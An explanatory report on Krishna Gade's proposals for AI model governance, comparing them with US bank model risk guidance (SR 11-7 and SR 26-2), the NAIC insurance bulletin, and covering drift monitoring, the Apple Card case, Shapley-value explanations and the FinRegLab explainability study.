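# Krishna Gade on AI governance and model risk management in banks and insurers

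## Gade's work and the rules for models in banks and insurers

Krishna Gade is the co-founder and chief executive of Fiddler AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells software for monitoring and explaining AI systems. He argues that companies should govern AI roughly as banks have long been told to govern their statistical models. Companies would list their AI systems, have people who did not build them test them, formally decide which may be used, monitor those in use and keep records throughout. In his view, publishing a statement of ethical principles accomplishes none of these things.

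Before he worked on AI governance, Gade was an engineer at Microsoft, Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. He worked on data systems and on ranking systems, which choose the results or posts a person sees and their order. At Facebook he worked on "Why am I seeing this?", a feature that shows users why a post appears in their feed. He founded Fiddler in 2018 to offer other companies explanations of their own systems.

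Gade sells the tools he recommends. A bank that accepts his argument will probably want software for monitoring and recording, and Fiddler is one of the suppliers. His argument may still be right, but his account of how badly companies need such tools deserves the same skepticism as any vendor's.

On 2 or 3 November 2026 (trade reports differ), the security company CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Fiddler. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price. The Wall Street Journal put it at $400 million, mostly in cash, with some stock to be handed over in stages, according to Otto (2026), *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*. In Deutscher (2026), *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, Gade commented on AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools and other software.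 He said companies have to know what their agents are doing, step in when one goes wrong and be able to explain why. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the last quarter of its fiscal year, which ends on 31 January 2027 (CrowdStrike, 2026). No report of a closing had appeared by 5 December 2026.

### What banks were told in 2011

The best-known statement of the bank practice that Gade uses as his template is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its letter number. It was supervisory guidance, though people often describe it as a regulation. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it for banks and examiners to use in judging how well a bank managed its models. It is typically worded in terms of what banks "should" do. Banks still had reason to take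 it seriously, because examiners worked from it and the text includes the phrase "supervisory expectations". A few related duties did have the force of law. According to a footnote in the letter, the "advanced approaches" capital rules contain explicit validation requirements for the banks they cover.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the same guidance in 2017 with technical changes. The text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), sets out the duties in full.

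This guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers credit scores, as well as methods based partly or wholly on expert judgement if they produce a number. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, and the agencies trace it to two sources. The model may contain an error, introduced anywhere from the choice of data to the computer code, or the bank may use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. Such misuse can be deliberate, when the bank applies an old model to a new product, or unnoticed, when its customers and markets change. Model risk management, or MRM, is the work of finding, testing, limiting and recording both kinds of risk.

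The framework mainly addresses harm to the bank, through financial loss, poor business decisions or a damaged reputation. It only indirectly addresses harm to an applicant who is wrongly turned down because of a faulty score. This matters to anyone who wants to use the framework as a general pattern for responsible AI, because it was developed around a narrower concern.

### One credit score, from design to retirement

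Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within two years. (The case and its figures are invented; the duties come from the 2011 guidance.)

The developers begin by writing down what the score is for, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the bank is misusing the model. They then have to show that their data suit that purpose. This is difficult because a lender knows how its past borrowers repaid but much less about the people it rejected, and many new applicants will resemble the people it rejected. Under the guidance, the developers should track and analyse a gap like this so that users of the score know about it. They should also justify any proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for something they could not observe, and take particular care with data from outside suppliers.

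The developers then test the score. They check accuracy and stability, try extreme inputs, and see how the score behaves in conditions far from normal, such as a deep recession. If the score feeds another model, such as one that estimates how much money to set aside for bad loans, they check the effect there too. The most important measure of quality depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank only ranks applicants, it needs "discriminatory power", the ability to separate good risks from bad, which is unrelated to discrimination in the legal sense. The estimated probability needs to be about right if the bank also uses it to set interest rates.

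The model then goes to independent validators, who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. The developers may do some of the validation themselves if an independent party critically reviews their work and adds its own tests. The validators examine the theory and the choice of variables, and they make small changes to the inputs to see how the output responds. If an extra $50 of monthly income changes an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

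The agencies want this step to provide "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. They name incentives, competence and influence as its conditions, and influence seems the hardest to fake. The FDIC text suggests looking for influence in a pattern of cases where validation led the bank to change a model or its use. If a validation team has approved everything for five years, the developers might be excellent, but an examiner would have reason to question whether the team's challenge is effective. When validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should hold the model back or allow it only under tight limits until someone fixes them. It should reject a model whose faults are too serious to fix.

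Once the score is in use, staff monitor it. They check that the incoming data remain accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They look for data drift, a change in live data relative to the training data that can make the model less accurate. They compare the score with an outside benchmark, such as one from a credit bureau, though close agreement is only limited evidence that the score is sound, since both could share a fault. They also study overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. If officers override it often, or if their decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs rebuilding.

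The firmest check is back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans and the model gave each a 4% chance of default. The expected number of defaults is 400. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, and the count should fall between 362 and 438 about 95% of the time. A count of 520 would call for an investigation but would not prove the model wrong, because defaults are not independent. A recession causes many at once, so the true range is wider than this calculation suggests. The outcomes take two years to observe, so the guidance has banks use early-warning measures in the meantime (missed first payments would be an obvious one here), but not as a substitute for back-testing.

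Each of these jobs needs an owner. The lending business owns the model and answers for its use and performance. Risk-control staff manage validation and have the authority to restrict the model. Internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works, without repeating the validation. Banks commonly call this division the three lines of defence. The board is ultimately responsible and should make sure total model risk stays within what it is willing to bear.

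The bank also enters the score in its model inventory, the firm-wide record of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, restrictions on use, inputs and their sources, outputs, known exceptions to policy, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Because a model's inputs can include other models, a good inventory lets the bank see which systems a bad data feed would affect. The fuller documentation behind the entry should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and where it fails. Developers often dislike writing this documentation, which is evidently why the agencies recommend incentives for it.

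A bank that buys the score from a vendor has much the same duty to check it, but has to do so differently. The bank may never see the code, so it relies on sensitivity tests, benchmarks and the results of its own loans. It also needs a plan in case the vendor is no longer available.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the earlier guidance with a shorter, looser text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the main principles, including effective challenge, but relaxes nearly all of them. It covers conventional models, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

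| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them are out |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Validation before first use | The norm, with exceptions where data are lacking | The norm, with exceptions such as an urgent business need |
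| Independence | Validators generally have no part in development or use and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one, with a suggested list of contents | "Common industry practice", with enough detail to understand the risks |
| Banks in view | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets |

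The invented credit score is still a model under the new definition, but a flat rule such as "refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years" would normally not be.

Materiality matters much more under SR 26-2 than under the 2011 guidance, which already allowed lighter treatment of less important models. It now has two parts, exposure (how much business depends on the model's output) and purpose (how important the task is). A score used to decide who gets into a $4 billion loan book is material on both counts and warrants rigorous oversight. For a model that predicts which customers will open a marketing email, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and notice if its use grows. Many banks sort their models into tiers along these lines. The agencies prescribe no tiers or cut-offs, so each bank sets its own, and a bank that finds validation slow and expensive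 has an incentive to put more models in the lower tiers.

The clearest change is in legal force. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A lender therefore need not fear a reprimand for departing from the guidance by skipping an annual review, but it could still face action if a score it failed to monitor caused ruinous losses.

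Along with SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve withdrew SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the documents that the OCC rescinded at the same time, including its copy of the 2011 guidance, the handbook booklet on model risk, and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which is the most relevant to lending.

This makes Gade's comparison weaker than it was when he set out his governance proposal in 2022. Banks still have a long-tested routine for governing models, but their supervisors no longer expect all of it. The agencies also offer little proof that the routine works. They base both versions on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and cite no figures on whether banks that validate more carefully lose less money.

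### Insurers

American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a "model bulletin" on insurers' use of AI, "model" here meaning a template for states to copy. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called it "interpretive" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. The law firm McDermott (2024) describes it as a reminder that existing insurance law, including the ban on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions insurers make with AI. Unlike the bank guidance, the bulletin considers consumers from the start.

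Under the NAIC model bulletin, an insurer should have a written AI programme that covers governance, notice to consumers, risk management and internal controls, vendor oversight, and answers to regulators' questions, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025). The controls include inventories of predictive models and documentation of how the insurer developed and uses them. The bulletin also encourages vendor contracts that give the insurer audit rights and oblige the vendor to cooperate when a regulator asks questions.

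Quarles counted 24 adopting states in March 2025. Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an NAIC representative put the figure at about half of the states, in full or in part, with several others considering similar measures. If "about half" is close to exact, few states joined in the year between. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no significant enforcement as of spring 2025. That may change, because a group of states including Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin has agreed to try out a common method for examining insurers' AI systems, which the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes in draft.

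Gade has said little in public about insurers, so readers have to infer how his argument applies to them from what he says about banks and lenders.

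## The 2022 proposal: five steps for governing models

Gade's company, Fiddler, published his proposal on its website in 2022 as *The New 5-Step Approach to Model Governance for the Modern Enterprise*. The MLOps Community, a network of machine learning engineers, reposted the article two years later and named Gade (2024) as its author.

Gade first gives two reasons why models need governance of their own, even though technology companies already know how to manage software risk. One is data drift, which usually makes a model perform worse without any visible fault. The other is opacity. A programmer can follow ordinary code from input to output, but even an expert may be unable to work out why a modern machine learning model made a particular prediction. Banks managed model risk through a series of human reviews designed for statistical models, which Gade thinks are now inadequate. Banks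 have more models, complex ones take longer to check, and many teams still keep their inventory in a spreadsheet and check live models only occasionally.

Gade made a similar argument on a podcast run by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies new technology in finance. Fiddler's condensed version, *Building Trust With AI in the Financial Services Industry*, lists four obstacles for a bank that wants to use AI in lending or fraud detection. Staff cannot see why the model reached a decision or how well it performs once it is live. The model may be biased, and there is no universal measure of bias to test it against. The fourth obstacle is that the compliance team may block the model for these reasons, and Fiddler concedes that the team is right to do so. Fiddler suggests that technology companies adopt more of the banks' rigour in validation, and that banks adopt more of the tools technology companies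 use to explain and monitor AI.

Data drift also affects ordinary credit scorecards, so the summary overstates the contrast when it says AI models suffer from drift "unlike traditional statistical models". Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, refer to decades of industry experience with the standard index for measuring it. AI probably makes it harder to trace how a drifting input affects decisions.

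Gade's proposal is more useful than his diagnosis because it turns responsible AI into a routine of tasks, owners and records. A company that only promises to treat people fairly hasn't told its staff what to do. If it tells them to compare approval rates between groups before launch, get a signature and file the results, an auditor can later check whether they did. Gade describes the tasks and records in some detail but says much less about the owners.

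### The five steps

The first step in Gade's workflow is *map*. In the previous section's invented example, the company would record the loan score and its training data in a single inventory of AI models, and set risk policies and approval criteria for each type of model. The 2011 bank guidance also calls for an inventory, but with less emphasis on training data. It suggests recording the names of the people responsible and any restrictions on the model's use, which Gade does not ask for.

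He also assumes that people will register their models. A panel of finance specialists he moderated in October 2020 had given him reason to doubt this. According to Fiddler's *Achieving Responsible AI in Finance*, many institutions struggle to track all the models they use, partly because staff may have incentives to build some "under the radar". Owners may not know who uses their models, so a change to one can break another without anyone noticing. An inventory tool helps less with hidden models than with forgotten ones. Under the FDIC text, internal auditors should check that the inventory is complete, but Gade gives auditors no role in his five steps.

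To *validate* the score, the company runs automated checks on input quality and bias. Staff also use explanation tools to find faults and to answer questions from customers and regulators. Gade wants the fairness checks to cover intersections of protected groups, which is sensible because a lender could approve 60% of men and 60% of women and still approve only 40% of women over sixty. The bank guidance has no comparable fairness test. Gade never says that the people who choose and read the checks should be different from those who built the model, though this omission matters somewhat less since the agencies relaxed their wording on independence in 2026.

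Automated checks also miss conceptual errors. The October panel discussed a model that predicts restaurant companies' revenue from consumers' card spending. Money spent at Chipotle is revenue for the company because it owns its restaurants, but spending at McDonald's is much less closely tied to company revenue because the business is largely franchised. Even if the spending data passed every quality check, the model would still be wrong for McDonald's because the developer made a false assumption about the business.

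A human must then *approve* the model before launch, and the company stores the approval with the documentation. Gade proposes reusable templates that generate much of the paperwork, which should help with developers who dislike writing it. He does not say who must give the approval, so the head of the lending business could approve a score that the same business wants to use. Under the 2011 guidance, even risk-control staff may allow a model to be used before full validation only temporarily, with limits and a deadline.

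The company then *monitors* the score continuously, with alerts for drift, bias, outliers, missing values and inputs outside their normal range. This is more demanding than the guidance, which lets the frequency of monitoring depend on the model and the risk. The pandemic showed why frequency can matter. Jacob Kosoff, then head of model risk at Regions Bank, told a panel in December 2020 that the best predictor of card fraud was whether the customer had presented the card in person. When customers moved their shopping online that spring, fraud systems suddenly detected large amounts of fraud. An annual review would have caught the problem far too late. Gade does not mention overrides, and although he calls for performance tests, he does not specify back-testing against actual defaults.

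The last step is to *improve*. Staff prepare responses to known situations, such as holiday peaks in payments. If monitoring detects bias, they can switch some groups of customers to a "shadow" model that runs alongside the main one. Gade wants companies to act quickly. Under the more cautious FDIC text, banks should validate material changes before using them and test the old and adjusted models side by side against real outcomes. A bank can do both if it validates the shadow model in advance, but Gade does not make that a condition, so a bank following his proposal could switch customers to an unvalidated model.

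### One drift alert, worked through

Suppose the loan score uses each applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, and the bank sorts applicants into three bands. The population stability index, or PSI, compares the shares in training with the shares among live applicants:

PSI = sum over all bands of (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

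| Debt-to-income band | Training share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / training) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | | 0.241 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no band can cancel out another. A PSI of zero means the shares are identical.

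Whether 0.24 is alarming depends on which rule the bank follows. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) traces to a text by Lewis a rule of thumb that treats anything from 0.1 up to 0.25 as a small change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2. Sudjianto and Burakov set it at 0.10 and say that a model above it needs recalibrating. The bank could therefore cite a published threshold whether it only recorded the result or started work on the model.

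The choice of bands also affects the index. If the analyst merges the low and middle bands, the shares go from 80/20 to 60/40 and the index for the same applicants falls to 0.196, just under the *Metric Hub* threshold.

Sample size is another complication. With 10,000 loans in the training data and 1,000 live applicants, the standard error that Sudjianto and Burakov propose is about 0.016, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.21 to 0.27. Their formula treats the differences in shares as known exactly. Allowing for sampling error in those differences roughly doubles the width of the range, to between 0.18 and 0.30. With very large samples, by contrast, a significance test will pick up trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the split is stable,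 though few lenders would consider the change important.

Even a precise index does not show what caused a shift. More indebted people may be applying, or another department may have started counting rent as debt. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Each person then has one more enquiry on file and is scored as riskier, but is no more likely to default. The index does not show the direction of a shift either. It would still be 0.24 if the shares had moved from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20, towards less debt.

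Most importantly, the bank cannot tell from the index whether the score has become less accurate. Suppose the true default rates in the three bands are 2%, 4% and 8%, and the model has them right. The shift toward riskier applicants raises expected defaults from 3.8% to 5.0% of loans, and the model predicts this correctly. If instead the shares stay the same but the default rate in the high band doubles to 16%, total defaults rise to 5.4%. The model does not predict the increase, and the index for debt-to-income is zero. Gade's article does distinguish changes in inputs (feature drift), in outcomes (label drift) and in the relation between them (concept drift), but an index calculated on an input detects only feature drift.

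According to Fiddler's podcast summary, some customers set alerts at 10% or 20% drift and might find, for example, that debt-to-income has shifted. An alert like that is a good reason to investigate, but someone still has to find out what changed and, once repayments are known, compare them with the predictions.

### Where the figures come from

Gade supports his diagnosis with three numbers: up to 6 to 12 months to validate a complex AI model, about $80 billion a year spent by the US financial industry on "model compliance", and close to $320 billion in fines on US institutions between 2008 and 2016. He presents them as findings from a research paper, *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020). Chen worked at J.P. Morgan's AI research group, so the paper draws on some inside knowledge of banking. It mainly lists problems and proposes a design for more automated governance,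 and it contains no new data on costs or review times.

Kurshan and colleagues write that the whole review often takes "close to a year or longer", but they cite no source. Gade's figure covers only validation, which is one part of that review. Still, their explanation for the delay is plausible. Each committee wants a final, locked version of the model, and a significant change requested by one committee makes the developers start over. The model ages in the meantime, which is a problem in fields such as payment fraud, where criminals can change tactics within days.

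Other published figures on validation times are scarce and old. *Model risk governance policy*, an unsigned web page that appears to reproduce a 2017 McKinsey benchmark, gives one to 17 weeks for US banks and up to 30 weeks for European ones. The source is weak and probably covers few complex AI models, so it cannot refute Gade, but it does suggest that six months was well above the normal range for US banks.

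Gade's article misquotes the $80 billion figure by adding the word "model". Kurshan and colleagues, citing a 2019 Thomson Reuters report, give it as what US financial firms spend on all compliance. How much of that goes to models is unknown.

Kurshan and colleagues took the $321 billion fines figure from a Boston Consulting Group paper and wrongly attributed the whole sum to US institutions, and Gade repeated their claim. Toh (2017), in *Banks Have Paid $321 Billion in Fines Since the Financial Crisis*, reports that the total covers banks worldwide, with North American banks paying about $204 billion. The reported offences also don't appear to involve bad models. Bloomberg's *World's Biggest Banks Fined $321 Billion Since Financial Crisis* lists money laundering, market manipulation and terrorist financing, and DW's *Financial crisis bank fines hit record sum* adds the rigging of benchmark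 interest rates and breaches of US sanctions. Weak detection software may have contributed to some of the money-laundering cases, but banks with perfect credit models could still have incurred most of these fines, so the figure doesn't support an argument for model governance.

Newer data on inventories partly support Gade. In a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Deloitte (2025) found that 24% still relied on Excel. Small banks averaged 58 models, medium ones 132 and large ones 365, so his "hundreds or thousands" for a typical bank looks high for all but the largest. Deloitte also found that model counts had been stable since 2023, whereas Kurshan and colleagues had cited growth of 10–25% a year.

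Part of the growth may now be recorded outside the model inventory. In surveys by the Risk Management Association, a bankers' body, the share of respondents with AI tools who listed them in the model inventory fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. In a 2026 survey described in ProSight's *Professionals Assess Practice Under SR 11-7, Durable Themes for SR 26-2*, 59% of respondents said their institutions record AI systems separately from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Gade wanted everything in one place. Separate lists can work, but a bank then needs extra effort to see when an AI system depends on an ordinary model or supplies one with data.

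Some of Gade's recommendations also come from Kurshan and colleagues. His fifth step repeats their proposals for scenario-based responses and shadow models in almost the same words, and much of his list of things to monitor resembles theirs. His article credits them for their analysis of the problem but not for these ideas.

### What the bank risk managers wanted

Gade had heard from people who run model risk in banks before he published the five steps. At the December 2020 panel, Agus Sudjianto, then head of model risk at Wells Fargo, said the bank had one independent evaluator for every three model developers (Fiddler, *AI in Finance Panel*). The two groups reported to different parts of the organisation to avoid conflicts of interest. Wells Fargo had fairly few evaluators by industry standards. RMA's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two developers per validator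 in 2022, though banks may count these jobs differently.

Kosoff said model risk staff must be "willing to challenge executives" and to tell them their model is wrong. Regions was considering having new model developers spend their first six months on the model risk team, so they would learn what validators look for before building anything themselves.

Sri Krishnamurthy, who runs the training and advisory firm QuantUniversity, warned that a team that puts the newest tools first learns to operate them, "but you won't have the conceptual grounding". In a 2021 conversation with Gade, which Fiddler published as *Achieving Responsible AI in Finance With Model Performance Management*, he said that one organisation might have fifteen PhDs building models, while another has one or two risk staff, probably not machine learning experts, who must judge a model they can access only through a vendor's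 interface. Gade proposed a shared dashboard. Because data scientists build a model, hand it to risk management, and perhaps leave another team to run it, he wanted everyone to see the same information throughout the model's life.

This would help the two-person team a good deal, because automated checks save scarce time and a common record makes it harder for developers to withhold an awkward result. Sudjianto also wanted better tools, and complained that robustness testing was still largely academic and did not scale. Gade and the risk managers largely agreed on monitoring, which Sudjianto said "cannot be passive anymore".

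A shared dashboard can also weaken a validator if the developers decide what appears on it. Under the FDIC text, a model's developer is an important source of information but should not be the only one. Validators therefore need to be able to run their own tests, and need enough training to choose them. Gade's second step provides for the testing software but leaves the training to the company.

The five steps omit the separate reporting lines that Sudjianto described, but a company could add them without much redesign by naming an approver outside the business that wants the model and giving that person the power to refuse. Kosoff's requirement is harder to write into a workflow, because an approver who expects to suffer for refusing will tend to approve. The FDIC text suggests tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their critical work, and giving the head of validation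 enough rank to get problems fixed. Senior management would have to make those decisions whichever software the company bought.

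## Explaining a credit decision: Apple Card and the FinRegLab tests

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination and was frustrated that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then tweeted that he had also received a far better offer than his wife. Within days Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

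In its summary of Gade's FinRegLab podcast, Fiddler cites the case as a warning that financial firms adopting machine learning need a plan for dealing with bias, because nobody wants an incident like Apple Card's. Fiddler accurately refers only to "allegations", but the case has since become a weak example of a biased model.

The New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy has unequal results for a protected group. Lenders look at each person's own credit file, so spouses who share their finances can get different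 terms, though many complainants believed they were entitled to the same ones. For example, one spouse might have signed the mortgage and hold several cards while the other has a single card.

The department's regression compared people with equivalent credit files, so it cannot show whether women tend to have thinner files for reasons unrelated to how well they repay. The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. Its data covered only New York, which is not a community property state, so the couple who started the argument were presumably not in the sample.

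Apple Card is a better example of what happens when a bank doesn't explain its decisions. When the department asked about individual complainants, Goldman Sachs could identify the factors behind every decision. The bank therefore did not obviously lack explanation software, but its customers hadn't heard the reasons. The department criticised a rushed launch and a rule that made cardholders wait six months before appealing their terms. The bank dropped that rule after the story broke. Better-informed customer service staff might have prevented much of the trouble.

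### How Shapley values divide up a score

Fiddler says its explanation software uses Shapley values, a method the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Here the contributors are the model's inputs and the proceeds are its prediction. The software tests "what if" cases on the finished model, such as whether an applicant approved on a salary of $100,000 would still be approved on $80,000. Explanations produced this way are called post-hoc because they come from probing a finished model rather than reading its structure.

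In an invented example, a lender's baseline applicant has a 10% predicted risk of default. High debt alone raises the prediction to 22%, a short credit history alone to 14%, and the two together to 34%, which is 24 points above the baseline. The software divides those points between the two inputs by changing them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds.

| Order of changes | Added by high debt | Added by short history | Total |
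|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 22 − 10 = 12 | 34 − 22 = 12 | 24 |
| History first | 34 − 14 = 20 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 24 |
| Average | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The two problems add 12 and 4 points separately, and another 8 only when they occur together. The method gives half of those 8 points to each input. That is a reasonable convention, but other splits would also fit the data.

For a model with a set N of n inputs, the general formula for input i is:

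φᵢ = sum over all subsets S of N that leave out i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so software such as the popular SHAP package works from samples. Some versions also replace inputs independently of each other. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can produce impossible applicants, whose debt has changed while their debt-to-income ratio has not.

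Even a correct attribution is easy to misuse. An applicant who hears that debt accounts for 16 points might expect that clearing it would cut the prediction from 34% to 18%. The model would give 14%, because clearing the debt removes the whole combined effect, and the 16 points include only part of it. The applicant's real chance of default may not change by the same amount. If the debt built up after a job loss, paying it off from savings won't restore the lost income.

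The attribution also doesn't show that a reason is fair. The New York regulator noted that payday lenders seldom report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear in credit files. A borrower who has repaid five payday loans may therefore have no record of them on file. "Short credit history" would then accurately explain the model's output but leave out the loans the borrower repaid.

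The answer also depends on the baseline. If the lender compares the same applicant with someone who has high debt but a long history, and therefore a 22% risk, short history gets all 12 remaining points and debt gets none, which is also correct.

### What lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require American lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. According to Blattner and colleagues, regulators discourage giving more than four reasons and don't prescribe a method for finding them. A lender may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who barely qualified, so two lenders could lawfully give different reasons for the same score.

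A Shapley value is at most a step towards such a notice. The lender still has to translate technical inputs into reasons a person can understand, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". It also has to include reasons from outside the model. If the lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, that rule is the reason, whatever score the model gave the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of methods that approximate a complex model, but it didn't say how.

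The New York regulator said lenders had to give reasons only for denials, which left out most people who were unhappy with their Apple Card limit. Blattner and colleagues say the duty also covers refusals to raise the limit on an existing account.

The federal rules on disparate impact changed much more in 2026. Since 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*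 (2026).

The CFPB argues from the text of the Act, which lacks the effects-based wording found in some other discrimination statutes, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the question when Blattner and colleagues wrote in 2023.

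Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states recognise them for other loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards among the products most affected. A federal examiner who followed the new rule in a case like Apple Card would look only for intentional discrimination, which removes one reason for a card issuer to pay for the fairness checks Gade recommends. The rule's other major changes do not concern reasons for denial, so lenders still have to give them.

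### What the FinRegLab study tested

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested whether explanation tools find the right reasons. Fiddler was one of seven companies that took part, along with Arthur, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic centre. Blattner and colleagues masked the companies' names in the results and changed the labels between parts of the study, so outsiders cannot tell how Fiddler performed.

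The researchers took credit bureau records for more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models to predict serious card default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, used all 652. Four of the companies added six models of their own.

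For the test on credit denials, the researchers treated 3,000 people as refused, all with a default risk above 10% according to the XGBoost model. Each tool had to pick the four inputs that mattered most for each person. No one knows the true answer for a complex model, so the researchers used two indirect checks. They looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on those four inputs and counted how many the model would accept. If the tool had found the real reasons, the model should accept few of them. The researchers also improved the four inputs and counted how many refused people would then pass.

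| | Raw SHAP | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: refused applicants who then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: refused applicants who then pass | 9% | 16% | 2% |

"Raw SHAP" tools choose the inputs that raised the person's predicted risk the most. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex one around a single applicant, and on complex models it did little better than chance. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by absolute size, and roughly a fifth of their similar applicants were acceptable to the model. This poor result probably comes from a basic mistake, since an input that lowered someone's risk by 18 points has a large absolute value but cannot be a reason for refusing them. A lender that buys a tool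 based on Shapley values therefore also has to use it properly, which it can check by running the same tests on its own model.

These results support the method Fiddler uses, but they don't cover the notice an applicant receives. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide many input names, so no one could test whether the tools' output led to clear and accurate reasons. The study therefore provides no evidence for Fiddler's advertised claim that its explanations are in "accessible language".

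The tools did worse when the researchers asked for a realistic route to approval within a year. The suggested changes got 80% of refused applicants accepted by the logistic regression, with an average of eight changes each, but only 36% accepted by XGBoost, with an average of 62. One tool reached 98%, but it proposed 235 changes per person, too many for anyone to follow. In about a third of cases, the reasons a tool gave for refusal had nothing in common with the changes it recommended.

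Goldman Sachs took a simpler approach with "Path to Apple Card", which gave some declined applicants steps to take, such as paying on time and reducing card debt. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how many would have qualified anyway.

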